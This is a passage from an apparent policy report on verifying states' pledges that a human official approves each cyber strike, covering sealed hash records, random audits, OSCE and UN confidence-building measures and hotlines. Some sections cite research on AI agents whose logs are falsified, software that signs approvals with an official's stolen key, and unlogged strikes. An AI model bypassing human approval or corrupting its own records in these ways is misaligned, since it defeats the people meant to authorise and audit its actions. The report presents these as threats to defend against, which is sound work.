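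A state can also change its laws. The June memorandum rescinded Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, and its associated guidance, in a single sentence. A statute is harder to undo, and a constitution harder still. Herpig noted in 2023 that Germany would have to amend its constitution to give federal police the intrusive cyber powers the government wanted. B at least gets a warning when a change is public, but not when it is secret. Because the August memorandum has a classified annex, foreign governments can't be sure that its published approval rule has no unpublished exceptions.

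### What counts and findings of breach add

Overseers can publish how many strikes they approved without revealing the operations, and others can use those counts to detect unapproved strikes. Suppose state A's commission reports that it approved three strikes last year and that nobody used an emergency procedure. If victims can prove that A carried out five, at least two had no approval. To hide this, A would have to falsify the count or persuade the commission to do so, and either would involve more people in the breach. The check works only if the commission counts each strike separately, since one approval might otherwise cover several.

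Some overseers already publish figures of this kind. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner reports every year on warrant use and errors. In the Netherlands, the intelligence services need a board's approval before they hack, and the board reports how many requests it found unlawful.

Overseers have also exposed serious breaches. In 2022, a separate Dutch oversight committee ordered the intelligence services to destroy five bulk data sets they had kept unlawfully. In January 2023, a British tribunal found that MI5, the domestic security service, had held people's data unlawfully for years. In May 2023, the US government released a surveillance court's opinion that described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of intelligence data.

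These cases concerned surveillance, where citizens and campaign groups had a stake in the outcome. Nobody in A's parliament represents the patients of a clinic in C, so overseers might examine strikes abroad less closely. Still, the overseers in these cases made findings that embarrassed their own governments, which overseers under government control would have avoided.

A record of such findings also makes later silence more informative. Say B believes there is a 20 per cent chance that A broke the pledge last year, and the overseer then reports no breach. If the overseer would have found and published a breach half the time, Bayes' rule lowers B's estimate to:

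(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

If the overseer would have published only one breach in twenty, a report of no breaches lowers the estimated chance of a breach only from 20 to 19 per cent. A clean report is therefore more credible when the government lets its overseers publish the breaches they find. The most useful annual figures for checking the pledge would be the numbers of approvals, refusals, breaches and uses of any emergency procedure, perhaps released a year late to protect operations.

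### When only one side has overseers

B can still publish a law, even though it may have no parliament that can refuse its government, no independent commission and no newspaper that would print a leak. China's counter-espionage law, which Herpig notes was amended in April 2023, lets state security organs use "technical investigative measures". Article 37 requires strict approval procedures but does not specify who approves, and it sets up no outside body to check. A foreign government that suspects a breach of such a rule doesn't know whose approval to ask about.

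B can learn a good deal about A's rules from A's statutes and overseers, but A learns very little about B's. If A wants B's restraint in return for its own, domestic law won't provide evidence of it, and A's legislators may ask why they should restrict their own officers.

A's law may not reassure B either. Officials who have never worked under an independent overseer may assume A's commission takes orders too. Some laws also look threatening from abroad. The 2018 American provision requires high-level authorisation, but it names four countries as targets, and their governments may well read it as a licence to attack them. Chesney mentions a Chinese scholar and former army colonel who called the wider US strategy of operating inside adversaries' networks destabilising.

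C is a more promising audience, especially if it has its own overseers who know what a real inspection involves. To convince C of its pledge, a closed state would need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting that state's institutions, such as records its officials could not rewrite later.

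## Sealed records of each approval

After a disputed strike, State A can always say an official approved it. A sealed record could back up that claim without exposing A's targets and evidence beforehand. Gubrud and Altmann proposed such records for armed drones in 2013, and much of their scheme also applies to cyber responses.

### A glass box for armed drones

Because inspectors cannot rule out an autonomous option in a drone's software, Gubrud and Altmann wanted evidence about each attack afterward. The control station would record what the operator saw on screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands the console received, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. Those codes might be stored in physical keys that each person had to guard, and the weapon would not work without them.

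The state would keep the part of the recording from just before the target was chosen to the order to fire. A device on the console would compute a hash of that recording and store it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software would be open for anyone to study. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would visit from time to time to check the boxes and copy the hashes and times into a central store.

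Each drone would be registered with the organisation and carry a second glass box, which would detect the shot, record the time and store a hash of the drone's data. Right after the attack, the console's box would send its hash and time stamp to the drone's box to show that the two had been in contact.

The console's time stamp for the order has to be earlier than the drone's time stamp for the shot. If the console records an order at 14:03:07 and the drone records a shot at 14:03:09, the order could have caused the shot. If the drone fired at 14:03:05, it did so before anyone at that console gave the order. The right sequence doesn't prove that a person gave the order. Software could have issued it, so the scheme also films the operator's hands. The two clocks also have to agree. If the drone's clock ran three seconds slow, it would record a properly ordered shot at 14:03:09 as 14:03:06,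 and the shot would look unauthorised.

Under the scheme in Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the organisation would pick attacks at random, or challenge suspicious ones, and ask for the original recordings once they no longer mattered to the fighting, probably within about a year. It would then compute the hash again. A match would show that the state had not altered the recording since the deposit. Armed forces already record remote attacks routinely, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible. The scheme is still a concept, and Altmann writes that it needs development and testing, and that researchers should study systematically how a state might cheat.

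### The same record for State A

A's approvals suit this method well, because the official works from a digital file and takes minutes over it.

| In the drone scheme | In State A's version |
|---|---|
| Video of the screen and the operator's hands | The file the official read, with targets, evidence, expected effects and risk to bystanders, plus how long it was open |
| Physical keys for operator and commander | A signing key inside a small device that each listed official carries |
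| Registered drone | Registered tool, identified by the hash of its exact version |
| Order to fire | Release token, a single-use code without which the gateway will not launch the tool |
| Glass box on the console | Recorder at the gateway, which deposits each hash with an outside body |
| Glass box on the drone | No direct equivalent |
| Later request for the recording | Later request for the file |

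A signing key is a secret number that never leaves the official's device. The device combines it with the hash of the file to produce a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this device signed this file. A would register the public keys of its listed officials in advance.

Suppose that at 02:10 A's software traces the attack on the grid to a server in C and prepares a file. The official opens it at 02:14, reads the logs, checks whether the hosting company could act instead, and signs at 02:31. The gateway sends a hash of the signed file to the outside body, here called the depositary, which returns a signed receipt timed at 02:31:04. The gateway issues a release token only after it receives this receipt. The token names one server and one version of the tool, and expires after 24 hours. The tool disables the server at 02:32, and the gateway deposits a second hash,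 this time of the tool's activity log.

The receipt is a change from the 2013 design, in which inspectors depend on the glass box's clock. A could set back its own gateway's clock but not the depositary's. Waiting for the receipt adds about a second to a seventeen-minute review.

Each record would also contain the hash of the one before, so A could not remove a record from the middle without changing every later hash. But someone could still delete the whole log or replace it with a new one, as *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots run by language models, points out. The paper recommends storing the latest hash with a separate service, and suggests that high-risk systems might do so after every privileged action. A makes few strikes, so it could easily do this after each one.

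The depositary can't be A's cyber command or a company that works for it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes the general point that a log's operator can't be trusted when it is a party to the dispute. If there were only one depositary, even a neutral one, B could knock it offline to delay A's response or bribe it to show different logs to different people. *NovaFabric* (2026) addresses the risk of conflicting logs by having several independent witnesses countersign the log before anyone relies on it. A could name five depositaries in different countries and require receipts from any three, which would also make the system harder to knock offline. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold hashes even before states agree on a treaty, so A could begin alone.

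### When the weapon is code

A drone can carry a physical recorder, but A's cyber weapon may be a short series of commands. Even if A attached a recorder to its tool, the recorder would run on a computer in C, and whoever controls that computer could tamper with the recorder.

Altmann suggests a variant for weapons that destroy themselves on impact. The weapon sends its data to the control station beforehand, and the station computes and stores both hashes. A's gateway could do the same for a cyber tool. But both records would then come from A, so a match between them would be weaker evidence than a match between two separate boxes.

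A recorder on the cables leaving A's cyber headquarters would be harder for A to control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for such a device for AI data centres. The device hashes everything that enters or leaves, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres so each side can watch the other's equipment without trusting its processors. Reviewers of A's strike could ask for the traffic sent between 02:00 and 03:00 and check that every outgoing attack command matches a release token.

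Cankaya and colleagues have run a software simulation but have not yet built the hardware. They expect small hidden channels to remain. In their worst case, the operator of a very large AI cluster could smuggle out data at about 40 megabits a second, enough to steal a one-terabyte AI model in under three days. A command to disable a server may need only a few hundred bytes, so a channel a thousand times slower could still carry several commands a second. The device also records nothing if A launches the strike from another building.

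The server in C may be the best substitute for the box on the drone. The hosting company's monitoring logs should show when the server failed, and A can't easily alter them. If they record the failure at 02:32, the depositary's receipt shows that the approval came first. If they record it at 02:20, A struck before its official had signed. This comparison is even better than the one in the drone scheme, because the second time comes from the victim's records.

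It works only if C notices the failure, keeps its logs and has an accurate clock. A could also plant dormant code at 01:00, get approval at 02:31 and let the code take effect a minute later. Under the model clause, altering the server at 01:00 would already be a breach, but C would need to find traces of the earlier intrusion to prove it.

### What a random check would find

Suppose A recorded 40 operations in a year, and two of them had no valid approval. Reviewers choose 20 at random and open those records. They miss both breaches only if both are among the 20 records they left closed. The chance that the first is there is 20 in 40, and the chance that the second is there too is then 19 in 39. So the chance of finding at least one is:

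1 − (20 × 19)/(40 × 39) = 1 − 380/1,560 ≈ 0.76

The table gives the chance of finding at least one breach for other numbers.

| Records opened, out of 40 | 1 unapproved | 2 unapproved | 4 unapproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 24% | 43% |
| 10 | 25% | 44% | 70% |
| 20 | 50% | 76% | 95% |
| 30 | 75% | 94% | over 99% |

Sampling is more efficient when there are many records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in a thousand, regardless of the total traffic. With only 40 operations, reviewers must open a large share of the records to be confident, and each one may reveal a secret. A's own oversight commission could open all 40 and let foreign reviewers open five or ten.

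A 76 per cent chance of exposure is far above the 20 per cent that, on the earlier figures, was enough to make a false pledge no longer worthwhile. But a state that cheats deliberately is unlikely to deposit a record with the signature missing. Random checks are more likely to find an approval that had expired, a target added after the official signed, or a signature from someone not on the list. These mistakes come from carelessness, and A's own government would want to know about them.

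The checks would also expose fraud in which A stockpiled approvals to cover strikes that no human had approved. Over a year, an official might sign 1,000 spare approvals for servers that looked likely to attack. If A's software struck one of these servers without asking for approval, A could produce a genuine signature that predated the strike. But the depositary would hold 1,040 hashes for 40 operations, and in a random sample of 20, about 19 would be approvals that A never used. A few unused approvals would not suggest fraud, because some attacks stop before the response begins, but A would have to explain hundreds.

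### The operation nobody recorded

Better cryptography does not solve the completeness problem, which is that A can leave operations out of its log. If A carried out 42 operations and logged only the 40 approved ones, reviewers could open all 40 records and find nothing wrong.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves the point by comparing two possible histories. In A's case, one history could be a year with 40 approved strikes, and the other a year with the same 40 plus an unapproved strike that A never logged. A's files, signatures and hashes would be identical in both years, so no test of those records alone can distinguish the two or justify the verdict that an official approved every strike.

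Refuting A's claim therefore takes less evidence than supporting it. Reviewers can refute it with one strike that they can attribute to A and that is missing from a complete log of approvals. To support it, they need evidence from someone other than A that would have revealed any unapproved strike. Without either kind of evidence, Zhao calls the claim "undecidable". The proofs assume that the outside records are accurate, and Zhao illustrates them with an invented case about an office email agent rather than a test.

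In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that write and repair software. They made the program controlling one agent falsify its own log in 28 runs. The program left out a reply from the AI model in half of the runs and made up a sentence in the other half. The log's hash chain passed every check, because a hash shows only that nobody changed an entry after the program wrote it.

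Careful reading didn't help much. In a separate test, a panel of human readers noticed 37 per cent of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the clean ones. Comparing the record with a second log, which the test environment kept outside the agent's control, worked far better. In one set of runs, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records.

These results are strong evidence for a second record-keeper, but Dai and colleagues controlled the whole environment in which the agents ran. Nobody has such complete control over the environment in which A's cyber units operate. The hosting company in C sees only its own servers, A's commission sees only what officials bring to it, and a device on the cables records only the traffic from one building, so even together they would miss some strikes.

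Sealed records still help C when it has already traced a strike to A. A can't forge an earlier deposit, so it must either produce a matching record or admit that it has none. This fixes the main weakness in the 30-day rule for answering complaints described earlier, as long as other states treat a missing record as a breach. If the log had been lost, Zhao would rightly call the factual question undecidable, since a missing record doesn't prove that approval was never given. A should still accept the blame for the loss, because it chose to make the pledge and only it can protect its files. Otherwise it could avoid blame by losing a file on purpose.

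### Hidden systems and borrowed keys

A could keep a second set of tools that it never registered, and no technical method can rule this out. AI agreements face the same difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, distinguish between keeping monitored AI chips within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They conclude that as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first of these tasks to become unmanageable. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. Hidden cyber tools are probably even harder to find, because an unapproved strike may need only one laptop.

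A can partly address this by making it a crime to use an unregistered tool, which gives insiders a specific offence to report. For registered systems, Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes a "heartbeat", a signed message sent at regular intervals. If A switched off its gateway's recorder for an hour, the missing heartbeats would show the gap, but they would not reveal a second gateway.

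Software might also use an official's key. If the key is a file on A's network, an AI agent could find it and sign approvals itself. Ganesan proposes a passkey, which is stored on a phone or security device and needs a human gesture, such as a touch, each time it signs. The passkey signs the hash of one action, so software can't reuse the approval for another. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway on this principle and tested it, but only with simulated approvers and language models in place of people.

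Like the gateway, these designs don't protect C from a dishonest A, which supplies the devices and could build one that signs without anyone touching it. The depositary could issue the devices instead, or a member of A's independent commission could add a second signature. Either change would make fraud harder by involving people outside the cyber unit, but a determined government could still pressure them or fake the second signature.

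An official can also touch the device without reading the file, and no record can show what the official understood. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a signature proves that a key granted authority, but neither the signature nor more cryptography can prove that a person intended the particular result.

### What the records give away

The depositary cannot learn anything about a file from its hash, but it could infer from the number and timing of hashes when A is busy, for example if forty arrived in one night. Because the gateway waits for a receipt before each strike, a corrupt employee of the depositary could warn B shortly beforehand.

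A could hide the pattern by making one deposit every minute, or 525,600 a year. Each would be the hash of either a single approval or random filler. The official's approval would wait up to a minute for the next deposit. A year later, A would tell reviewers which deposits held real approvals, and reviewers could ask it to open some of the others to show that they held only filler. If A had hidden 1,000 spare approvals among those others, opening 3,200 at random would have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. Opening filler reveals no secrets, so reviewers could check a great deal of it.

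Reviewers would still learn how often A strikes, but later. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that even narrow reports on AI training could reveal the pace of a laboratory's work. States would also have to consider what a rival with better software might infer from old data. Daley wants monitoring designed to let the inspected state check exactly what others have collected and kept, but accepts that "some leakage is irreducible."

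Opening the evidence in a file is more dangerous for A. If A traced the attack by reading B's messages, the evidence could reveal that to B. A can reduce the danger by hashing each part of the file separately and then hashing the list of hashes. It could later open the parts that give the approver, the time and the target, and leave the evidence closed. Reviewers would hash the opened parts, combine those hashes with the hashes of the closed parts, hash the full list and check that the result matched the deposited hash.

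Each part needs a long random number added before hashing. Without it, B could guess the contents of a short part by hashing every possible value and looking for a match. For example, the older and still common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and an ordinary computer could hash all of them in well under a day.

If A keeps the evidence secret, C learns that an official approved the strike but not whether the official had good reason to. A's commission could read the evidence and vouch for it, but C may not trust the commission. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the underlying data, could prove that one of the listed officials signed without revealing which one, but they can't show that the evidence was true. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the amount of computation required as the main obstacle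 to using such proofs for AI. Checking one signature takes much less computation. The paper also notes that secure areas on chips are faster but require trust in the manufacturer.

A may also want to destroy old files so that nobody can steal them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log in which the operator can erase encrypted contents without breaking the chain of hashes. This would also let A erase an embarrassing approval, so the pledge should require A to keep each file for a minimum period, perhaps two years, and treat early erasure like any other missing record.

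### What people have built

Programs routinely compute hashes and check signatures, and *Agent Flight Recorder* cites established standards for trusted time stamps and for public logs that only allow additions. A could build its system from these existing parts, but no published account describes a state doing so for cyber operations.

A state could not simply buy AI agents that already keep suitable records. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen software frameworks for running agents and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them. Specifications for such records are starting to appear. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) calls for a signed receipt for each action, showing the approver, the decision and the time. *Mandato* (2026) proposes digitally signed mandates for AI agents and a chained record of what they do, but its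 evaluation is only planned.

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) comes closest to the subject of the pledge, although it deals with automated defence inside an organisation's own systems. It proposes sending the record of each decision through a one-way channel to a store that the AI agent can't rewrite, and requiring two people to approve the most drastic actions. An organisation passes its evidence test if at least 95 per cent of the required items are available after an incident. With twenty items, an organisation could lose the record of approval and still pass, so that record needs a separate test, which *SecODD* includes for the most drastic actions. Kang and colleagues applied the framework to two invented failures and did not deploy it.

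Work on agreements about AI development is at a similar stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of verification: security features in AI chips, taps on the links between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could start using the last three with little preparation, but they could probably evade the first three, which are technical, until researchers made substantial progress. In the December 2026 overview *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, still judged the technical tools unready for use. The layers are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. A power meter would not detect a cyber strike, so the most useful layers for checking the pledge would be network taps and people willing to talk.

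| Work | What A could use | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud and Altmann | Sealed records and two time stamps | Concept for drones |
| Kodathala and colleagues | Gateway that runs only the action a person signed | Built and tested, without human approvers |
| Dai and colleagues | Second log outside the agent's control | Built and tested on programming tasks |
| *aiAuthZ* | Log with erasable contents | Built, and released with experiments |
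| Cankaya and colleagues | Hashes of all traffic leaving a site | Design and software simulation |
| Ganesan | Passkey approvals and a heartbeat | Design |
| Kang and colleagues | One-way evidence channel and dual approval | Design applied to two invented cases |
| Zhao | Rules for when records settle a claim | Proofs and an invented case |

None of the tests involved a government that was trying to cheat and controlled the building, the officials and the signing devices. Zhao outlines an experiment that A and C could adapt without exposing real operations. On a practice network, one team would carry out approved and unapproved strikes, then delete some records and re-sign the shortened log. A second team would try to identify the unapproved strikes, and the organisers would count how many it found, how many approved strikes it wrongly flagged, and how often it correctly judged the records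 inconclusive.

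## Confidence-building measures on the OSCE model

Sealed records are most useful after someone has traced a strike to State A. Confidence-building measures (CBMs), such as routine exchanges of information and named contacts, start earlier, while relations are calm.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has the best-developed cyber confidence-building measures. Its 57 member states in Europe, Central Asia and North America include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, so rivals like A and B may sit in the same meetings. China, Iran and North Korea are not members, so a pledge meant for them would need another channel.

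### Sixteen voluntary measures

OSCE states adopted 11 cyber confidence-building measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. All 57 states made a political commitment to follow them, according to the OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*, but the measures are not legally binding. Fourteen of the 16 texts contain the word "voluntary" or "voluntarily". In 2017 the states stopped adding measures to concentrate on carrying out the existing ones.

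None of the measures mentions human approval, but states could use six of them for parts of an approval pledge. The table draws on Pleil (2025), in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, which compares the records of six international organisations.

| OSCE measure | What states agreed to do | How A could use it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Consult each other to reduce misperception and tension | Answer C privately about a failed server | Exercises in 2024 and 2025, no real case |
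| 7 | Share strategies, policies and how they organise cyber security | File the model clause and the list of approving posts | Over 200 documents online by 2019, somewhat less use since |
| 8 | Name a contact and report changes within 30 days | Name someone who can answer questions about approval | All but one state has named a contact |
| 9 | Share national terms and definitions | Publish what A means by "approval" and "own networks" | A glossary of over 2,000 terms |
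| 10 | Exchange views over OSCE channels, including a network linking capitals | Send notices and replies securely | Mostly threat reports |
| 13 | Support protected channels and clarify how to handle requests | Add a standard form for questions about approval | Nine message templates |

Measures 3, 8, 10 and 13 together form a procedure for a crisis. Suppose the server in C fails at 02:32 and its logs point to A. C's contact fills in the template for requesting information and sends it to A's contact over the OSCE network. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, C can ask for consultations. Pleil notes that this procedure suits a government that would rather not accuse anyone in public, perhaps because an accusation would expose its own capabilities or weaknesses.

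None of the nine templates was written for the approval pledge, but A and C could agree on a tenth. On it, C would give the server's address and the time it failed, and ask whether A disabled it and whether a listed official approved doing so. A could reply with the depositary's receipt for the sealed record.

The glossary has a more limited use. Serbia volunteered to lead on it, and in 2020 a team of students found more than 1,800 terms in 225 official documents. The OSCE has since dropped the aim of agreeing on common definitions, because governments have political disagreements about the terms themselves. B can know what A has promised without accepting A's definition of approval. But if B then makes a pledge in the same words with its own definitions, the two states may have promised different things.

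### What the participation figures hide

In a 2023 booklet, the OSCE reports that the share of members applying at least one of the 16 measures rose from 61 per cent in 2015 to 98 per cent in 2022. One measure is a low threshold. The booklet also reports that 56 of the 57 members had named a contact, which alone would produce the 98 per cent figure.

Pleil rates each measure separately. Eleven are widely implemented, if the glossary counts without the common definitions. Four have made less progress, and one has too little data to judge. Some of these ratings are generous. Measure 3, on consultations, counts as widely implemented because states have written procedures and practised them, although no state has yet used it in a real incident. Measure 6 gets the same rating mainly because most members have cybercrime laws, which they would have passed anyway.

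The contact network has the strongest record. About 60 per cent of members had named a contact in 2015. The OSCE's secretariat has run communication checks since 2016, now twice a year. Contacts must either confirm their details within 24 hours or work through an invented cross-border incident within 48. Pleil describes the response rate as good overall. The secretariat doesn't track how often states use the directory, and it reports the results of the checks anonymously, so B can't learn from them whether A's contact answers. A could fix this by publishing its own results.

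Some states have described using these measures. The Czech Republic warned others about attacks on hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Germany shared details of a 2023 attack on a company that runs computer systems for town councils. Kazakhstan asked another state for information during an incident, which is closer to what C would need, though Pleil does not name the other state or report its answer. Warnings are easier to send than accusations, so the Czech and German cases are weak evidence of how A would respond to an awkward question.

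Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a much harder test. Pleil finds that the war badly damaged trust and blocked other areas of OSCE work, while cyber meetings, checks and exercises continued. Germany used the contact network more from May 2022 because of the tension. This is good evidence that contacts can survive a war between members, but not that they lead to restraint, since Denmark told the UN in 2022 that Russia's aggression, including its malicious cyber operations, ran directly counter to confidence-building. B therefore shouldn't take A's regular attendance at meetings as a sign that A keeps its promises.

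Other regions have done less. The ASEAN Regional Forum has a contact directory but otherwise holds only one or two cyber workshops a year. These workshops have brought together officials from China, Russia and the United States, but political disputes have blocked many of the forum's proposals. West African states adopted three cyber measures in 2024 but have not yet carried them out.

### The UN's contact directory

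A pledge addressed to the whole world would have to go through the United Nations. *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces the idea of a global contact directory to reports by government experts in 2013 and 2015. The directory opened in May 2024 with contacts from 92 states, and about 120 had named contacts by mid-2025. The directory is one of eight voluntary measures that UN members have agreed on.

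UN officials test the directory twice a year by sending every contact a message to confirm within 48 hours. In 2024, 60 to 70 per cent replied. With 120 of the UN's 193 members listed and a response rate of 65 per cent, the chance that a randomly chosen member is listed and replies in time is roughly:

(120 / 193) × 0.65 ≈ 0.40

The figure is rough because the tests took place when fewer states were listed, and a real emergency might get more attention. Most states name both a technical and a diplomatic contact, which also improves the odds of reaching someone.

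Under the agreed procedure, C's contact calls or emails A's contact, describes the incident and asks for information. A's contact either answers or promises to look into it and, where appropriate, estimates when a reply will come. The two then choose a channel for the details, because the directory does not store sensitive messages. A does not have to reveal whether it carried out the strike.

States discussed the directory repeatedly in July 2026, at the first substantive session of the Global Mechanism, the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security. According to the United Nations transcript for 23 July, Argentina argued that connection tests are not enough and that states need the confidence to use the directory when it matters. Australia warned against overwhelming contacts with requests. Vanuatu pointed out that the same few officials often have to run several networks. Overload matters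 for the pledge because B could overwhelm A's contact with complaints about strikes that never happened.

The larger powers disagree about where these measures should lead. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by NAIIS, an NGO that takes part in the forum, reports that Russia wants legally binding agreements as well as a better directory. The EU regards the directory as a voluntary tool for use when other means are lacking, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement UN Global Mechanism ICTs International Security First Substantive Session*. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* notes that the forum has inherited two decades of such divisions along with the agreed measures.

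States at the session discussed AI mainly as a threat. UNIDIR's summary, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, records that they described it as a force multiplier that finds software flaws, speeds up attacks and helps less skilled attackers. It also records a request not to duplicate the UN's other discussions of AI. None of the first 16 delegations to speak on CBMs on 23 July mentioned AI, so none proposed telling other states when software may act alone.

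It could soon be raised in the forum's new group on emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure. Australia and Egypt lead the group, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the first meetings of the forum's thematic groups for 7 to 11 December 2026.

### A stronger model from conventional arms

The OSCE also has an older and more demanding set of measures, the Vienna Document, whose current version dates from 2011. It covers conventional forces such as tanks, armoured vehicles and combat aircraft. Members exchange information about their forces, budgets and plans, and any member can question what another has submitted. The document also provides for inspections, visits, cooperation after dangerous incidents, and advance notice and observation of certain military activities. A state that deploys a major new type of weapon must demonstrate it to all the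 other members.

Nicolò Miotto, writing in *OSCE Insights* (Friesendorf and Kartsonaki, 2025), argues for applying parts of this system to military AI. Miotto gives the example of a drone whose AI navigation fails, sending it into a rival's airspace. The rival might mistake this for an attack. Under the Vienna Document's rules on dangerous incidents, the drone's owner would explain the fault through a named contact, and the rival could ask for clarification. States could also share their AI budgets and military doctrines, and discuss them at existing meetings of senior officers.

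Miotto doesn't expect members to amend the Vienna Document soon, given the war in Ukraine, so proposes that states adopt these steps voluntarily. Miotto also accepts that states are unlikely to let rivals inspect AI software, because it is secret and hard to test, and suggests concentrating on hardware instead. For example, an army could show that an armoured vehicle steers itself without handing over the code.

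This solution does not transfer directly to cyber operations, because A has no vehicle to show. Miotto thinks states are unlikely to demonstrate their military cyber capabilities, and research cited in the chapter suggests that rivals won't let each other observe cyber exercises, though friendly states might. But the approval pledge concerns a procedure, so A can show people how an official approves or refuses a strike without showing them the tools that would carry it out.

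### A package for the approval pledge

A could combine the OSCE's cyber measures with the Vienna Document's practices of notification, demonstration and observation. No state has tried the package proposed below.

| Step | What it would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly statement of who approves | A's official rule, and how it changes from year to year | Whether A's cyber units follow it |
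| Notice when the rules change | That A announces its public changes on time | Secret changes |
| Demonstration on a test network | That A has a gateway that can block unapproved strikes | That A uses the same gateway in real operations |
| Observed exercise | How officials review and refuse strikes while others watch | How they behave unobserved |

**The yearly statement** would contain the model clause, the list of posts, A's definitions, any exceptions, and the overseers' count of approvals and refusals. A could send it to OSCE members under measure 7 and to the UN's Cyber Policy Portal, a public collection of national documents that UNIDIR runs. The statement would be useful mainly because readers could compare it from year to year. If one year's text required an official to have "reviewed" each operation and the next required only "oversight", foreign lawyers would want to know why.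 A late or missing statement would also be easy to spot.

Before weakening the pledge, A would give the 90 days' notice proposed earlier. It would report changes to the listed posts within 30 days, as OSCE members do for their contacts. If a leak later revealed a secret change, A couldn't claim that it had revised its policy in good faith, because it would have left a false statement uncorrected.

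**The demonstration** would take place on a small network with no connection to real targets. A would install its gateway and a harmless dummy tool that switches off a test server. Visitors from C and other states would then try to get the tool past the gateway without valid approval, for example by using an expired signature, swapping the target after the official had signed, or having the software generate its own approval. They should also send some properly approved commands to check that the gateway doesn't simply block everything.

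Visitors can work out how many attempts they need. If the gateway let through 5 per cent of unapproved commands at random, the chance that it would block 60 in a row is:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

Sixty clean results would therefore make a failure rate of 5 per cent or more unlikely for the kinds of command the visitors tried. The failure rate for tricks that nobody thought to test would remain unknown.

**The observed exercise** would test the officials who approve responses. A would invite observers into a mock operations room and give these officials invented files, including some they should refuse, for example because a clinic shares the target server. An official who approves 40 per cent of bad files has a 92 per cent chance of approving at least one if given five, assuming each decision is independent. Officials will take more care while observers are watching, so a good result would show that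 they can review a strike properly, but not that they usually do. A bad result would be more informative, because they would have failed despite taking extra care.

The exercise is the riskiest step for A. Observers would learn how long approval takes and what evidence satisfies the officials, which the model clause was written to keep secret. A could reduce the risk by using invented evidence and setting artificial time limits. It should probably first invite allies and neutral states like C, because they are more likely to take part and less likely to exploit what they see. B would then have to rely on their reports, and may trust a neutral state's account more than that of A's allies.

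### Are such measures only symbolic?

Sceptics object that CBMs are symbolic, since governments can attend every meeting and carry on as before. Much of the record supports this objection. The OSCE's cyber measures have no verification system, states have never used the consultation procedure in earnest, and about a third of UN contacts failed to answer a test message. *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact*, an OSCE project page, concedes that the organisation's own contact network has "significant untapped potential".

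The usual reply is that regular contact is valuable in itself. Pleil counts dialogue as a core outcome and warns against judging CBMs only by what they visibly produce. Tonga told the July 2026 session that when attackers hit its health system the previous year, established relationships brought rapid help and led to a joint public attribution with Australia and New Zealand. This is evidence that existing relationships speed up help between partners, but it is much less certain that the same habits would calm a dispute between A and B. Pleil also notes that false-flag attacks and similar operations have never led to a conflict escalating, so there is no averted crisis that can clearly be credited to CBMs.

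If contact counts as success regardless of the outcome, nothing could show that CBMs had failed. A better test for the pledge would be whether C gets a useful answer sooner than it would have without CBMs. The communication checks could measure this if they included a mock complaint about an unapproved strike and A let others see its response time.

Taking part should also change B's view of A only slightly. Say B thinks there is an even chance that A is sincere, that a sincere state would accept the package 80 per cent of the time, and that an insincere one would accept it 60 per cent of the time. If A accepts, B's estimate that A is sincere becomes:

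(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57

If A refuses, the estimate falls to 0.33. On these invented figures, B learns more from a refusal than from an acceptance, because most states would accept whatever their intentions. A state that cancelled its demonstration after taking part for years would probably cause still more concern, and that warning might be the package's main benefit to B.

The package does more for C, whose main problem is finding out what happened. But C may still learn nothing if A's contact doesn't know about the strike. Contacts usually work in foreign ministries or computer emergency response teams, and a military cyber unit may not tell them about a secret operation. A would have to give at least one contact the right to ask a listed official, at any hour, whether an approval exists, and to pass on the answer. Even with that right, a deadline of 24 or 48 hours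 is far too long if A's and B's software is already striking each other's servers.

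## Hotlines and incident channels

A hotline is a direct link between two governments, staffed at both ends day and night. State A and State B could use one in the minutes after a strike, when a contact network with a 24-hour deadline is too slow. A hotline and an approval pledge also make each other more useful, because the wait for human approval leaves time for a call, and the reply gives the official more information than the software's file alone.

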